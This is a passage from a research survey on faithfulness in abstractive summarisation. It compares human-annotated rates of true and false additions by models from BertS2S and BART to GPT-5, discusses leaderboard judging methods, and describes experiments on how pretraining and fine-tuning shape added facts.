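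About a third of XSum's missing places were one step in Wikidata from something in the article, as Cambridgeshire is from Wimblington. A model that has learned some geography could supply these. The share may be too high, because one step brings in an average of 790 facts per article and some matches are likely coincidences. But Wikidata is also incomplete, which lowers the share.

The other two thirds are more worrying. If an article neither says where an event took place nor contains anything closely linked to the place, a model can only guess. Fine-tuning still rewards it for naming a place, because the reference summary names one. This would explain why models added unsupported content as often as journalists but were right much less often.

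### Judging one name at a time

Judging a whole sentence at once can hide true additions that appear alongside a mistake, so Cao and colleagues labelled names, dates and numbers individually. Their dataset, XEnt, covers 800 summaries that BART generated for randomly chosen XSum articles. Two of the researchers and three graduate students judged each of the 2,838 items. They first checked the item against the article and, if the article did not support it, against online sources.

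| Label | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5% |
| False addition | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 additions, 441 (51%) were true. The real share may be somewhat higher, since unverifiable additions counted as false. The annotators agreed well: their Fleiss's kappa, which is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81.

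The examples show how similar true and false additions look. Summarising an article about an abandoned chameleon found in Marl Park, BART correctly added that the park was in Cardiff. In a summary about the anniversary of a siege in Sydney, BART wrongly placed the siege at "the Waverley cafe". Both details are places, and both sound like something a reporter would include. Intrinsic errors were much rarer. In one, BART called the site of a collapse "Swansea Bay Power Station", when the article mentioned Swansea only as the home of a man who died at the site.

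Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, also separated true additions from errors, but let annotators mark any stretch of text. The annotators checked 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS, half from XSum and half from CNN/DailyMail. They labelled unsupported content "world knowledge" if Wikipedia confirmed it and an extrinsic error otherwise. In a BART summary that mentions "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", they labelled "Wayne" as world knowledge and "Manchester City" as an error. BART had assigned a much higher probability to "Wayne" than to the wrong team, a difference that some automatic tests exploit.

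Even without counting true additions, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained at least one extrinsic error. Cao and Wang argue that evaluators should stop counting world knowledge as hallucination, but their annotators struggled to apply the labels consistently. Kappa was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail, far below the agreement on XEnt. One likely reason is that they had to decide where each error began and ended, whereas XEnt's annotators judged preselected items.

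Cao and Wang attribute PEGASUS's lower error rate to its larger pretraining corpus. But Cao and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS and BART on 50,000 XSum pairs whose references named nothing absent from the article, and PEGASUS then added more outside names than BART. A smaller share of its names were also factual (85% against 92%). These percentages are weaker evidence because they come from an automatic classifier rather than human annotators, but the conflicting results still leave open whether a larger pretraining corpus makes additions more accurate.

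True additions do not always improve a summary. Xiao and Carenini give the example of an article about plans to move a statue of a Royal Marine away from the seafront in Portsmouth. PEGASUS wrote that the statue was in Hampshire, the county that contains Portsmouth. This addition is true but less specific than the article, so a count of true additions would include it even though it made the summary vaguer.

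### Why one study found a tenth true and another found half

About 11% of BertS2S's unfaithful summaries were true, compared with 51% of BART's additions in XEnt. The studies differ in at least five ways, some much more important than others.

The largest source of the gap is probably the unit of judgement. Under the rules of Maynez and colleagues, the Rooney sentence is one false summary, while under XEnt's it has one true addition and one false one. If each addition had a 51% chance of being true, independently of the others, a summary with two additions would be entirely true 26% of the time, and one with three 13% of the time. This cannot explain the whole gap, because XEnt has only about one addition per summary (862 in 800).

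XEnt also leaves out everything except names, dates and numbers. If a summary gets a school's name right but falsely says that the school sent pupils home, XEnt records no error. Maynez and colleagues counted such claims. In an example that Hugging Face reproduces, an annotator marked an entire sentence about the golfer Rory McIlroy leading a tournament as one extrinsic hallucination. Cao and colleagues noticed that annotators often did this when a summary missed the point of its article; such summaries are unlikely to be true.

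Requiring all three annotators to agree also lowers the share of summaries counted as true, though perhaps not by much. Their agreement about truth was very high, with a kappa of 0.88 for BertS2S, so few summaries can have failed because one annotator disagreed. The rule may have had more effect in the first round, where it removed cases from the count of hallucinations if annotators disagreed about whether something was an addition. Those cases were presumably often reasonable inferences.

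Including intrinsic errors makes little difference to the share of hallucinations that are true. XEnt's 51% excludes these errors, but counting all 55 as false would lower the figure only to 48%. In the BertS2S data, considering only summaries with an extrinsic hallucination changes the share that are true from 10.7% to 10.3%.

BART is newer than BertS2S and writes better summaries by most measures, but its summaries contain extrinsic errors about as often. Cao and Wang found such errors in 58.7% of BART's summaries, and the comparable figure for BertS2S is 57.5% (64.1% with an extrinsic hallucination, minus the 6.6% that were true). The two studies used different rules for agreement between annotators, so the match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent progress from a tenth to a half comes from counting names instead of sentences.

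A reader deciding whether to trust a whole summary needs the rate for sentences, which was very low for these models. The threshold calculation in the previous section applies to individual additions, so it uses the rate for names. BART's rate for names was 51%, just above the most lenient threshold in that section, 50%.

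## Human annotation of summaries from large language models, 2023 to 2026

BART and PEGASUS learned to add facts when they were fine-tuned on XSum, because its reference summaries are full of added facts. A large language model prompted for a summary has had little or no such training, so the facts it adds are more likely to come from pretraining. Annotators of these summaries have found fewer muddled facts and a greater number of plausible guesses, and they often disagree about which guesses are errors.

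### Guesses from indirect evidence

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and Alpaca-13B, a much smaller open model, summarise conversations. Some were chats that linguists wrote for the SAMSum dataset, and the rest were real spoken dialogues. The prompt set no limits on outside information. Two linguists marked every stretch of each summary that distorted the conversation or lacked evidence in it. The overlap between their marks had an F1 score of 67, where 100 would mean identical marks.

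About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error by this standard. The fine-tuned models did worse, even BART, the best of them. But GPT-4's error rate was still several times the rate of under 5% that an earlier study had reported for GPT-3's news summaries.

Many of the errors were what the researchers called circumstantial inferences, statements that indirect cues in the conversation make plausible but that nothing in it directly supports. In one chat, Greg tells Betsy he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", although nobody in the chat calls him that. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by the two large language models, compared with 1% of BART's.

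This difference does not isolate an effect of pretraining, since BART is pretrained too. BART had also learned from the datasets' short human summaries, while the prompted models wrote longer, more elaborate summaries that left more room for inferences. The figures are also shares of errors, not of summaries. Logical errors, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation, made up over half of the fine-tuned models' errors but only 17% of the large language models' errors, so all other types together make up a larger share for the large language models.

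A circumstantial inference uses general knowledge about how people live, much like Kintsch and van Dijk's restaurant example. The restaurant story makes its gist almost certain, but Johnny could be a stepson or a nephew. Such a guess could easily go wrong. When Peyton asks Cameron for a video game, Cameron replies "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ferracane and colleagues consider this plausible, but Greg also calls Betsy "honey", and GPT-4 inferred that they were a couple.

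These guesses are hard to classify as true or false additions. Greg, Betsy and Johnny are invented, so no search could establish how they are related. Under the formula, "their son" is a false addition because the document and outside knowledge together do not entail it, but "false" is an odd word for a likely guess that cannot be checked.

Ferracane and colleagues explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, but someone reading a summary doesn't and may want to be told. The researchers therefore think such inferences can be reasonable in summaries of casual conversation. They worry more about a summary of a doctor's appointment that infers diabetes from talk about blood sugar, because a wrong guess there could do much more harm.

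This study also counted true additions as errors, under a separate label, "World Knowledge". In one summary, a speaker plans to vote for "Joe Biden", though the speaker said only "Biden". The 23% therefore includes both mistakes and harmless details like "Jean-Claude".

### Benign, questionable and Out-Dependent

FaithBench, the collection by Bao and colleagues, gave annotators two labels for content that was neither consistent nor clearly unwanted. "Benign" was for supported additions that a reader would welcome, and "questionable" was for cases that people would classify differently. The labels let annotators record their doubts, but also made them guess what other readers would think.

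Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found that FaithBench's annotators had used the labels unevenly. One passage describes the Booker Prize in "its 46th year", and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. This is correct, but only someone who knows when the prize began can work it out. The annotators all marked it consistent, although it seems to fit their own definition of benign. In another case, a golfer hits two holes-in-one on a day that sees five in total, equalling a record. The summary misreads this as him tying the record by himself, yet two of the four annotators marked it questionable and one marked it benign.

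Ding and colleagues replaced both labels with conditions stated in logic. Their dataset, VeriGray, uses seven classes. The shares below combine all models, and the share for contradictions is the share of unfaithful sentences minus the share of fabricated ones.

| VeriGray label | Condition | Closest term used so far | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of everything in s | faithful | 61% |
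| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but D does not spell all of it out | faithful | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | true addition | 9% |
| Fabricated | D ∪ E ⊭ s, and D does not contradict s | false addition | 12% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | intrinsic hallucination | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings give different labels | none | under 1% |
| No-Fact | s makes no factual claim | none | the rest |

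"Fabricated" is broader than "false addition". The golfer's record falls under it, although every element of that sentence comes from the document.

Ding and colleagues took their documents from FaithBench, dropping those that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summaries. They kept the existing summaries by older models and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and the small model Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI did the annotation, and the second reviewed the first's labels.

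The annotators followed a decision tree, checking first whether a sentence made a factual claim and then whether the document supported it. If it did not, they searched Bing for outside evidence and had to cite a reliable web page before choosing Out-Dependent. To label a sentence unfaithful, they had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. Five language models then checked all the labels except Out-Dependent and Ambiguous ones, and the annotators looked again wherever any of the five disagreed.

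### The green jacket

VeriGray's main example comes from a report about Jack Nicklaus hitting a hole-in-one at the age of 75. It mentions that in 1963 he set an age record as the youngest wearer of a green jacket, and that he "collected his sixth in 1986". A model's summary describes him as having won the Masters Tournament six times. The label follows in four steps:

1. The sentence makes a factual claim, so it is not No-Fact.
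2. The document gives him six green jackets but does not explain that a jacket means a Masters title, so D ⊭ s.
3. Nothing in the document rules out six wins, so the sentence is not Contradicting.
4. Outside knowledge supplies the missing link, that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Six jackets then mean six wins, so D ∪ E ⊨ s, and the sentence is Out-Dependent.

This is quite different from adding "Jean-Claude". The shortened Juncker article does not give his first name, but any golf fan would understand from the golf report that it meant six wins. The model explained a phrase that the journalist had not. VeriGray gives both cases the same label, so its 9% includes explanations like this one as well as names, dates and places that a reader could not have found in the document.

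The example also shows how hard it can be to separate knowledge of language from outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues leave knowledge of language out of E and treat it as part of every document, so in the notation introduced earlier, K contains only knowledge of the language. But "green jacket" is arguably golfers' vocabulary for a Masters title. An annotator who saw it that way would label the sentence Implicitly-Supported, and it would count as faithful. "Their son" is similarly ambiguous because the knowledge left out of E includes pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey without stating it and the field Grice's principle comes from. Annotators could therefore disagree about whether Johnny's parentage is part of the conversation or a fabrication.

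VeriGray is also less strict than its formulas in how it treats quotations. If a document quotes a named source, a summary may state the content of the quotation as fact, even though "the minister said that exports rose" does not entail that exports rose. If the source is unnamed, the summary has to convey the uncertainty.

VeriGray's labelling scheme assumes that a source document never conflicts with the facts. This keeps the scheme logically consistent but leaves no label for cases where the document is wrong. A summary of the BBC's early report that corrected Nigel Farage to David Coburn would be labelled "Contradicting", the same as one that garbled the name. VeriGray therefore cannot measure how often a model's knowledge overrides its source, which is one of the main worries about outside knowledge.

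### Fewer false additions and more true ones

GPT-5 was unfaithful in about 6% of its sentences, and another 16% fell into the two uncertain classes, Out-Dependent and ambiguous. Nearly all of that 16% was probably Out-Dependent, because ambiguous sentences were rare overall. Roughly 22% of GPT-5's sentences therefore fail under closed-domain faithfulness, more than three times the 6% that fail under the looser standard.

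DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 had the highest share of sentences in the uncertain classes, at 16% each. Qwen3-8B was unfaithful in 32% of its sentences. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released over a year before GPT-5, had the lowest unfaithful rate at 3%. The 2,044 sentences are spread over about a dozen models, so the gap between 3% and 6% could be due to chance.

Maynez and colleagues also judged single sentences, because XSum summaries are one sentence long, so their results can be roughly compared with VeriGray's. They found that 11% of the BertS2S summaries with a hallucination were true. In VeriGray, the documents do not support 24% of summary sentences, and Out-Dependent sentences account for 9 of those 24 percentage points, or 38%. For GPT-5 the share is about 70% (16 out of 22), so what it adds to a document is usually true. These figures exaggerate the progress somewhat, because VeriGray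 counts explanations like the green jacket as true additions, and Maynez and colleagues required three annotators to agree that a summary was true. But differences in method seem unlikely to explain all of the rise from 11% to 70%.

In the earlier calculation, the threshold was 50% if a false addition does as much harm as a true one does good, and 75% if it does three times as much. A rate of 70% is above the first and just below the second. However, those thresholds apply to individual additions, whose rate should be higher than the rate for sentences.

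Ding and colleagues used a prompt from the software company Vectara that told the models to stick "solely" to the text in the passage. Most of GPT-5's Out-Dependent sentences were correct but still broke this instruction. In some cases the model may have had no way to detect that it was using outside knowledge. A model trained on thousands of golf reports is like someone who has always known what a green jacket is and may not realise that the phrase needs explaining. A prompt that allowed outside facts might produce many more of them, or more of the "Jean-Claude" type, but VeriGray did not test one.

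The documents are also unusually difficult, because Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from challenging cases. GPT-5 would probably do better on ordinary news. The selection may also be unfair to the older models, because their summaries come from FaithBench's hard cases, while the three newer models wrote new summaries.

A summary is more likely to contain an unfaithful sentence than the per-sentence rates suggest. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences. Ding and colleagues found that an unfaithful sentence made the next one only slightly more likely to be unfaithful, if at all, so the sentences can be treated as independent. At a rate of 6% per sentence, about 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain an unfaithful sentence (1 − 0.94⁵). Counting the uncertain classes as failures raises the rate to 22% per sentence and the share of summaries to about 71% (1 − 0.78⁵).

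### Errors that annotators overlook

All these counts depend on annotators noticing when a summary includes something the document doesn't. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators who give one verdict on a whole summary apply the strict rule that a single unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. They suspected that annotators accept a summary if most of it is right.

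Five open-weight language models marked each sentence of a summary 1 for faithful or 0 for unfaithful, and each summary was scored by both the minimum and the mean of its marks. The minimum is the strict rule, giving 1 only if every sentence is marked faithful. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence scores 0.67. If people follow the strict rule, their verdicts should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

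An error-prone judge could invalidate this test, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved that, for a strict annotator, the minimum still correlates better than the mean as long as the judges' error rate stays below a threshold. They labelled 492 sentences by hand and found error rates between 10% and 29%, below the threshold on every dataset.

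The mean did better for all five judges on two of the four datasets, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on the others. This is weaker evidence about human annotators than it looks. HaluEval's labels come from how its examples were made, not from people judging summaries. Half of its 20,000 examples are original reference summaries, which count as faithful by definition, and the other half are deliberately corrupted versions. When a judge marks a reference as unfaithful, the reason may well be that the reference diverges from its source. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, not summaries, and over half of the sentences checked by hand were fragments that nobody could label. Results were mixed on the other two datasets, which consist mainly of real summaries with human labels.

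More direct evidence comes from a manual check of sentences in those two datasets that all five judges had rejected but that appeared in summaries people had accepted. The researchers agreed with the judges on 15 of 23 sentences. So people do overlook errors, though only 2% of the accepted summaries in one dataset and 7% in the other contained such a sentence.

VeriGray's annotators judged sentences separately, so they could not have averaged over a summary in this way. But a sentence usually makes several claims, and an annotator might accept it because most are right. Zhang and colleagues tested this on TofuEval and MSumBench, two other datasets with human labels for each sentence. A language model split each sentence into about five claims, and five judges checked every claim against the source. The mean of the claim scores matched the human labels better than the minimum did in all ten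 comparisons. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the sentences that people had accepted in TofuEval, and in 9.8% in MSumBench. Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten such sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench.

If those samples are typical, roughly 5% of the sentences that people called faithful contained an error that they missed and all five judges caught. At that rate, VeriGray's annotators would have missed errors in about 4% of all GPT-5's sentences, and the share of its sentences that are unsupported would rise from 22% to about 26%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only 20 reviewed sentences. VeriGray's miss rate is probably lower, since a second annotator and five language models checked its faithful labels.

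Some of the overlooked errors may be true statements that are missing from the source. One MSumBench summary calls PLS, most likely Papillon–Lefèvre syndrome, a "rare autosomal recessive disorder". That syndrome is rare, but the source never describes PLS as rare. True additions should be easier to miss than false ones because they don't look wrong, and an annotator who already knows the fact may not notice that the document lacks it. FaithBench's annotators unanimously accepted "the 2014 prize". VeriGray's 9% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, except for borderline cases like the green jacket.

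### Leaderboards that treat true additions as errors

Human annotation is too slow to cover every new model, so public rankings use automatic judges and check their judgments against human ones. Two of the best-known rankings assess summaries for closed-domain faithfulness.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the stricter of the two definitions. Google's benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a request to summarise it, rewrite it or answer a question about it. The prompts tell the model to use only the document. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to answer the request. The instructions for two of the three original judges ruled out world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". A judge following them should fail a response for adding "Jean-Claude".

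Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts and replaced the judges. The best score was 83.6% under the old judges, for an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 74.2% under the new ones, for the more advanced Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score fell because the new judges caught more failures, not because models had become less faithful. In a test on 320 responses with human labels, the old judges missed most of the failures. The counts below are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

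| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly failed, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (old) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (new) | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. People had passed more than half of the responses that each judge failed. On average, the judges failed 30% of responses and people failed 21%, so the newer scores probably make models look less faithful than human readers would find them.

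Vectara relaunched its leaderboard in late 2025 with over 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to law. Its new prompt is even more restrictive than the one used for VeriGray: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A classifier called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. True additions and circumstantial inferences are errors here too, if the classifier detects them. Read literally, the prompt forbids even working out George Harrison's age from two dates.

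The three sets of results for GPT-5 show how much the method matters:

| | What gets a verdict | Who judges | Is a true addition an error? | Result for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGray | Each sentence | Two people | It has its own label | 6% unfaithful, 16% uncertain |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | The whole response | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, unless trivial | 30% failed |
| Vectara | The whole summary | HHEM | Yes | Over 10% hallucinated |

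GPT-5 is one of the judges that score its own responses in FACTS, which may raise its score slightly. In the first version, judges rated their own model's responses about three points higher than those of other models.

FaithJudge, a different Vectara project, gives a language model examples of human-annotated hallucinations before it judges, so its treatment of true additions depends partly on the annotators. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.9% for GPT-4o.

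### Whether models that know more are less faithful

The FACTS results also allow a rough test of whether stored knowledge reduces faithfulness. Cheng and colleagues gave the same 15 models 2,104 factual questions to answer without a document or a search engine. If models with more stored knowledge were more likely to add outside facts, the models that did best on these questions should score worse on grounding.

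| Model | Grounding score | Questions answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Across all 15 models, those that answered more questions from memory did not tend to keep to their documents less well. The correlation between the two scores is about +0.33, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models but gives no sign of a trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 kept to their documents equally well, although GPT-5 answered nearly twice as many questions from memory. These figures could still hide a trade-off, because a better-trained model tends to improve on both tests at once.

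Vectara's results suggest the opposite. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest on memory in the FACTS test, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of the leading models at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which like Gemini 3 Pro reason at length before answering, all had rates above 10%. Knowledge is only one possible explanation. Models that reason more may also infer more, which Vectara's prompt forbids, so some of these failures may be more like the inference "their son" than like "Jean-Claude".

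## Experiments on where the benefit of pretraining comes from

Leaderboards compare finished models, which differ in many ways. Pretraining on more text teaches a model more facts, but also gives it more training in writing English and copying from its input. To separate these effects, researchers have pretrained models on text that contains no facts and tested which words of a summary a model can predict without access to the document.

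### Pretraining on nonsense

In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) made up a language of 5,000 three-letter "words", such as "aaa" and "baa", and filled documents with words drawn from it at random. A model cannot learn facts, or even English, from such text.

Random words have no natural summary, so the researchers needed rules for writing one. They studied real summaries from 14 fields and listed 21 simple operations that the writers seemed to use, such as copying the first sentence or finding the largest number. Each artificial summary combined three of these operations. The researchers pretrained T5-small, a version of Google's T5 with 60 million weights, on 100,000 pairs of random text and artificial summaries. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 real summaries from CNN/DailyMail, 10,000 from XSum, and a few thousand each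 from Rotowire (match reports based on basketball statistics) and Rotten Tomatoes (summaries of film reviews).

| ROUGE-1 after fine-tuning | CNN/DailyMail | Rotowire | XSum | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining (random weights) | 9.86 | 4.02 | 15.49 | 10.17 |
| Pretraining on nonsense | 35.23 | 39.10 | 20.36 | 15.72 |
| Same operations on Wikipedia text | 34.06 | 38.57 | 22.27 | 19.16 |
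| Ordinary T5-small | 39.38 | 37.50 | 29.18 | 24.73 |
| Share of the ordinary gain that nonsense recovers | 86% | 105% | 36% | 38% |

On XSum, ordinary pretraining raised the score from 15.49 to 29.18, a gain of 13.69 points. Pretraining on nonsense text raised it to 20.36, a gain of 4.87 points, or 36% as much. On average, nonsense pretraining recovered 95% of the gain on CNN/DailyMail and Rotowire, but only 37% on XSum and Rotten Tomatoes.

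Pretraining on nonsense mainly taught the model to copy. In another version of the experiment, the model had to write out a nonsense document whose sentences had been shuffled, and pretraining on this task alone brought its CNN/DailyMail score to 28.63. When the task was changed so that the model wrote only the order of the sentences, the score fell to 7.24, lower than with no pretraining. PtGen, which has a built-in copying mechanism, scored 29.68 without any pretraining, and pretraining on nonsense hardly changed its score.

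The 86% for CNN/DailyMail also depends on how badly the model with random weights did. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, repeated the comparison with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The model with random weights now scored 18.9, the one pretrained on nonsense 32.0 and the one with ordinary pretraining 35.8, so nonsense gave 78% of the gain from ordinary pretraining. They also avoided the standard T5, because Google had included all the CNN/DailyMail training summaries in its pretraining data. Krishna and colleagues probably compared nonsense with that standard version, which would have made nonsense look less effective than it is on this dataset.

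Wu and colleagues then skipped pretraining and changed only the starting value of one type of weight, from 1.0 to 0.2. This raised the score from 18.9 to 28.2, more than half of the gain from ordinary pretraining. Much of the benefit of pretraining for a small model on CNN/DailyMail therefore comes from starting with weights that make it easier to train.

Both studies measured ROUGE, and neither checked whether the summaries were faithful. They show that on some datasets a model can produce words that match the reference summaries without stored knowledge, but a model pretrained on nonsense could still make more mistakes about who did what than one pretrained on real text.

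### The unexplained gain on XSum

Pretraining on nonsense text recovers 36% of the gain on XSum, and the scores for Wikipedia text suggest that facts account for only part of the remaining 64%. Replacing the nonsense with Wikipedia articles, while keeping the same operations, raised the share recovered from 36% to 50%. With a set of pretraining tasks from an earlier study, the share rose from 44% to 58%. Real text therefore added about 14 percentage points both times, and this increase reflects learning English as well as learning facts. Ordinary T5 was trained on far more text and on a different task, so its remaining lead could come from either difference.

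Knowing English probably matters a great deal on XSum, where copying is of limited use. A model pretrained only on nonsense has to learn from 10,000 examples that "killed" can replace "died". The results for Rotten Tomatoes support this. Its summaries are about as short as XSum's, and a verdict on a film presumably needs few outside facts, yet pretraining on nonsense recovered almost the same share of the gain as on XSum. In the comparison of TranS2S and BertS2S, most of the improvement from pretraining was also in faithfulness rather than in true additions.

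ROUGE makes the role of facts hard to measure because a model's score rises whenever it matches words the journalist added, whether or not they are facts. If the summary and the reference each have 23 words, the XSum average, each extra shared word adds 2 ÷ 46, or about 4.3 points. The gap between nonsense T5 and ordinary T5 is 8.82 points, or about two words per summary. ROUGE would count those words the same if they were "Jean-Claude" and "President" or "announced" and "plans".

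In the Juncker example, replacing "Mr Juncker" with his office and full name raised the score by almost 20 points. Facts would account for the whole gap between ordinary T5 and the model pretrained on nonsense if ordinary T5 correctly made an addition like this in 45% of its summaries and the other model never did. A model with 60 million weights is unlikely to be right that often, so facts probably explain only part of the gap.

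### Predicting each word without the document

Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, looked at individual words instead of total scores. For each word in a summary by BART, they compared three predictions:

1. The fine-tuned model predicts the word from the document and the summary so far.
2. The fine-tuned model predicts it from the summary so far, without the document.
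3. The pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, also predicts it from the summary so far, without the document.

Each prediction is a list of probabilities for every possible next word. The distance between two predictions P and Q is

D(P, Q) = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no likely words in common. If a model without the document makes almost the same prediction as the full model, the document was not needed for that word. The researchers counted a distance of up to 0.5 as agreement. They sorted the words of BART's XSum summaries as follows, with about 8% falling in between:

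| Does the pretrained model agree with the full model? | Does the fine-tuned model without the document agree? | Likely source of the word | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | General knowledge of language, common names and phrases | 17.6% |
| no | no | The document | 69.6% |
| yes | no | Pretraining | 2.5% |
| no | yes | Fine-tuning | 2.1% |

In a summary about the London mayoral election, for example, the model could write "Khan" after "Sadiq" without the source document. The words learned from fine-tuning include stock BBC phrases. About 0.5% of XSum's training summaries begin with a formula about a series of "letters from African journalists", which BART memorised and reproduced.

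The words from pretraining also revealed a possible overlap between the pretraining data and the test summaries, mostly on CNN/DailyMail. One summary begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie". Without seeing the article, pretrained BART gave "Jenner" a 99% probability of being the next word, although Kylie Minogue is also famous. The fine-tuned model, also without the article, gave "Minogue" an equally high probability. Xu and Durrett suspected that BART had been trained on this article or its summary. They searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages of the kind used for pretraining, and found long passages in common with 512 of the 11,490 test summaries in CNN/DailyMail, or 4.5%. The true figure may be higher, because they searched only three months of pages from the two news sites. When a test summary is in the pretraining data, the model may add a correct detail only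 because it has memorised that summary.

Pretraining and fine-tuning account for under 5% of words in the table, but this greatly understates the use of outside knowledge. A true addition usually follows from the document and outside knowledge together, which is why the definition has D ∪ E ⊨ s. For example, one article describes a mountain biker named Atherton who won the World Cup. BART wrote "UCI", the name of the sport's governing body, which the article does not mention. No single sentence shown in the example made this word more than 16% likely, but two sentences together made it 71% likely, so the method classes "UCI" as coming from the document.

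"Cameron" is a similar case. With no document, the model gave it a probability of 0.01 after "David". Showing the model just the word "minister" from the article raised this to 0.90. The article indicates that the summary is about the prime minister, and the model's stored knowledge supplies his name. A method that assigns each word to one source cannot describe this combination. It also does not check whether the result is true. For example, the summary that correctly added "UCI" also gave the rider Rachel Atherton's first name as Laura.

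### Tracing true additions to XSum

To find out where BART had learned the true information it added to summaries, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained model, one on XSum and one on CNN/DailyMail. Each copy learned to predict a name missing from a summary, given the document and the rest of the summary. Both copies had the same pretraining, so a name that only the XSum copy could supply had probably come from XSum.

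The researchers tested both copies on the additions that annotators had found to be true. For many of them, the XSum copy gave the name a high probability and the CNN/DailyMail copy a very low one. With names or numbers that the document supported, the two copies gave similar results. The comparison uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

σ(e) = log [P_XSum(e) / P_CNN/DM(e)]

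A value of 5 means that the XSum copy assigned the name about 150 times the probability. As a check, the researchers took the ten most similar articles from each training set and counted how often the added name appeared in them.

| True additions | Average appearances in similar XSum examples | Average appearances in similar CNN/DailyMail examples |
|---|---|---|
| XSum copy much more confident (σ ≥ 5) | 2.19 | 0.77 |
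| XSum copy no more confident (σ ≤ 0) | 2.85 | 2.46 |

The names in the first row appeared almost three times as often in XSum as in CNN/DailyMail, while those in the second row were common in both. A copy did well on names in its own fine-tuning data, which suggests that pretraining alone was often not enough. XSum's training and test articles were split at random from the same BBC archive, so the same politicians, towns and running stories occur in both. BART may well have learned "Jean-Claude" from the opening sentence of another article about Juncker.

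Part of this pattern may have another explanation. CNN/DailyMail summaries stay closer to their articles, so fine-tuning on them may teach a model to give a low probability to names it does know. A stricter test would be to remove every mention of certain names from XSum, fine-tune a model on the rest, and check whether it still supplies those names. Cao and colleagues did not do this, and they give no figure for the share of true additions that came from XSum, describing it only as "a large portion".

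### Why fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

XSum gives a model facts to add and also a reason to add them. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, trace the problem to log loss, the usual measure of error in training. Log loss is the average of −log p̂(y | D), where y is a human-written summary of document D and p̂ is the probability that the model gives it. It is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution p̂ is from the distribution p_ref of human summaries:

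KL(p_ref ‖ p̂) = −E[log p̂] + E[log p_ref]

The first term on the right is the log loss, and the second does not depend on the model. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. Training therefore pushes a model to do everything the human writers do, as often as they do it, including adding facts that are not in the document.

A hypothetical example shows how this leads to guessing. Suppose that a certain type of article never gives a location, but 60% of the reference summaries name one. Let q be the probability that the model names a place. The average loss from this choice is

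L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

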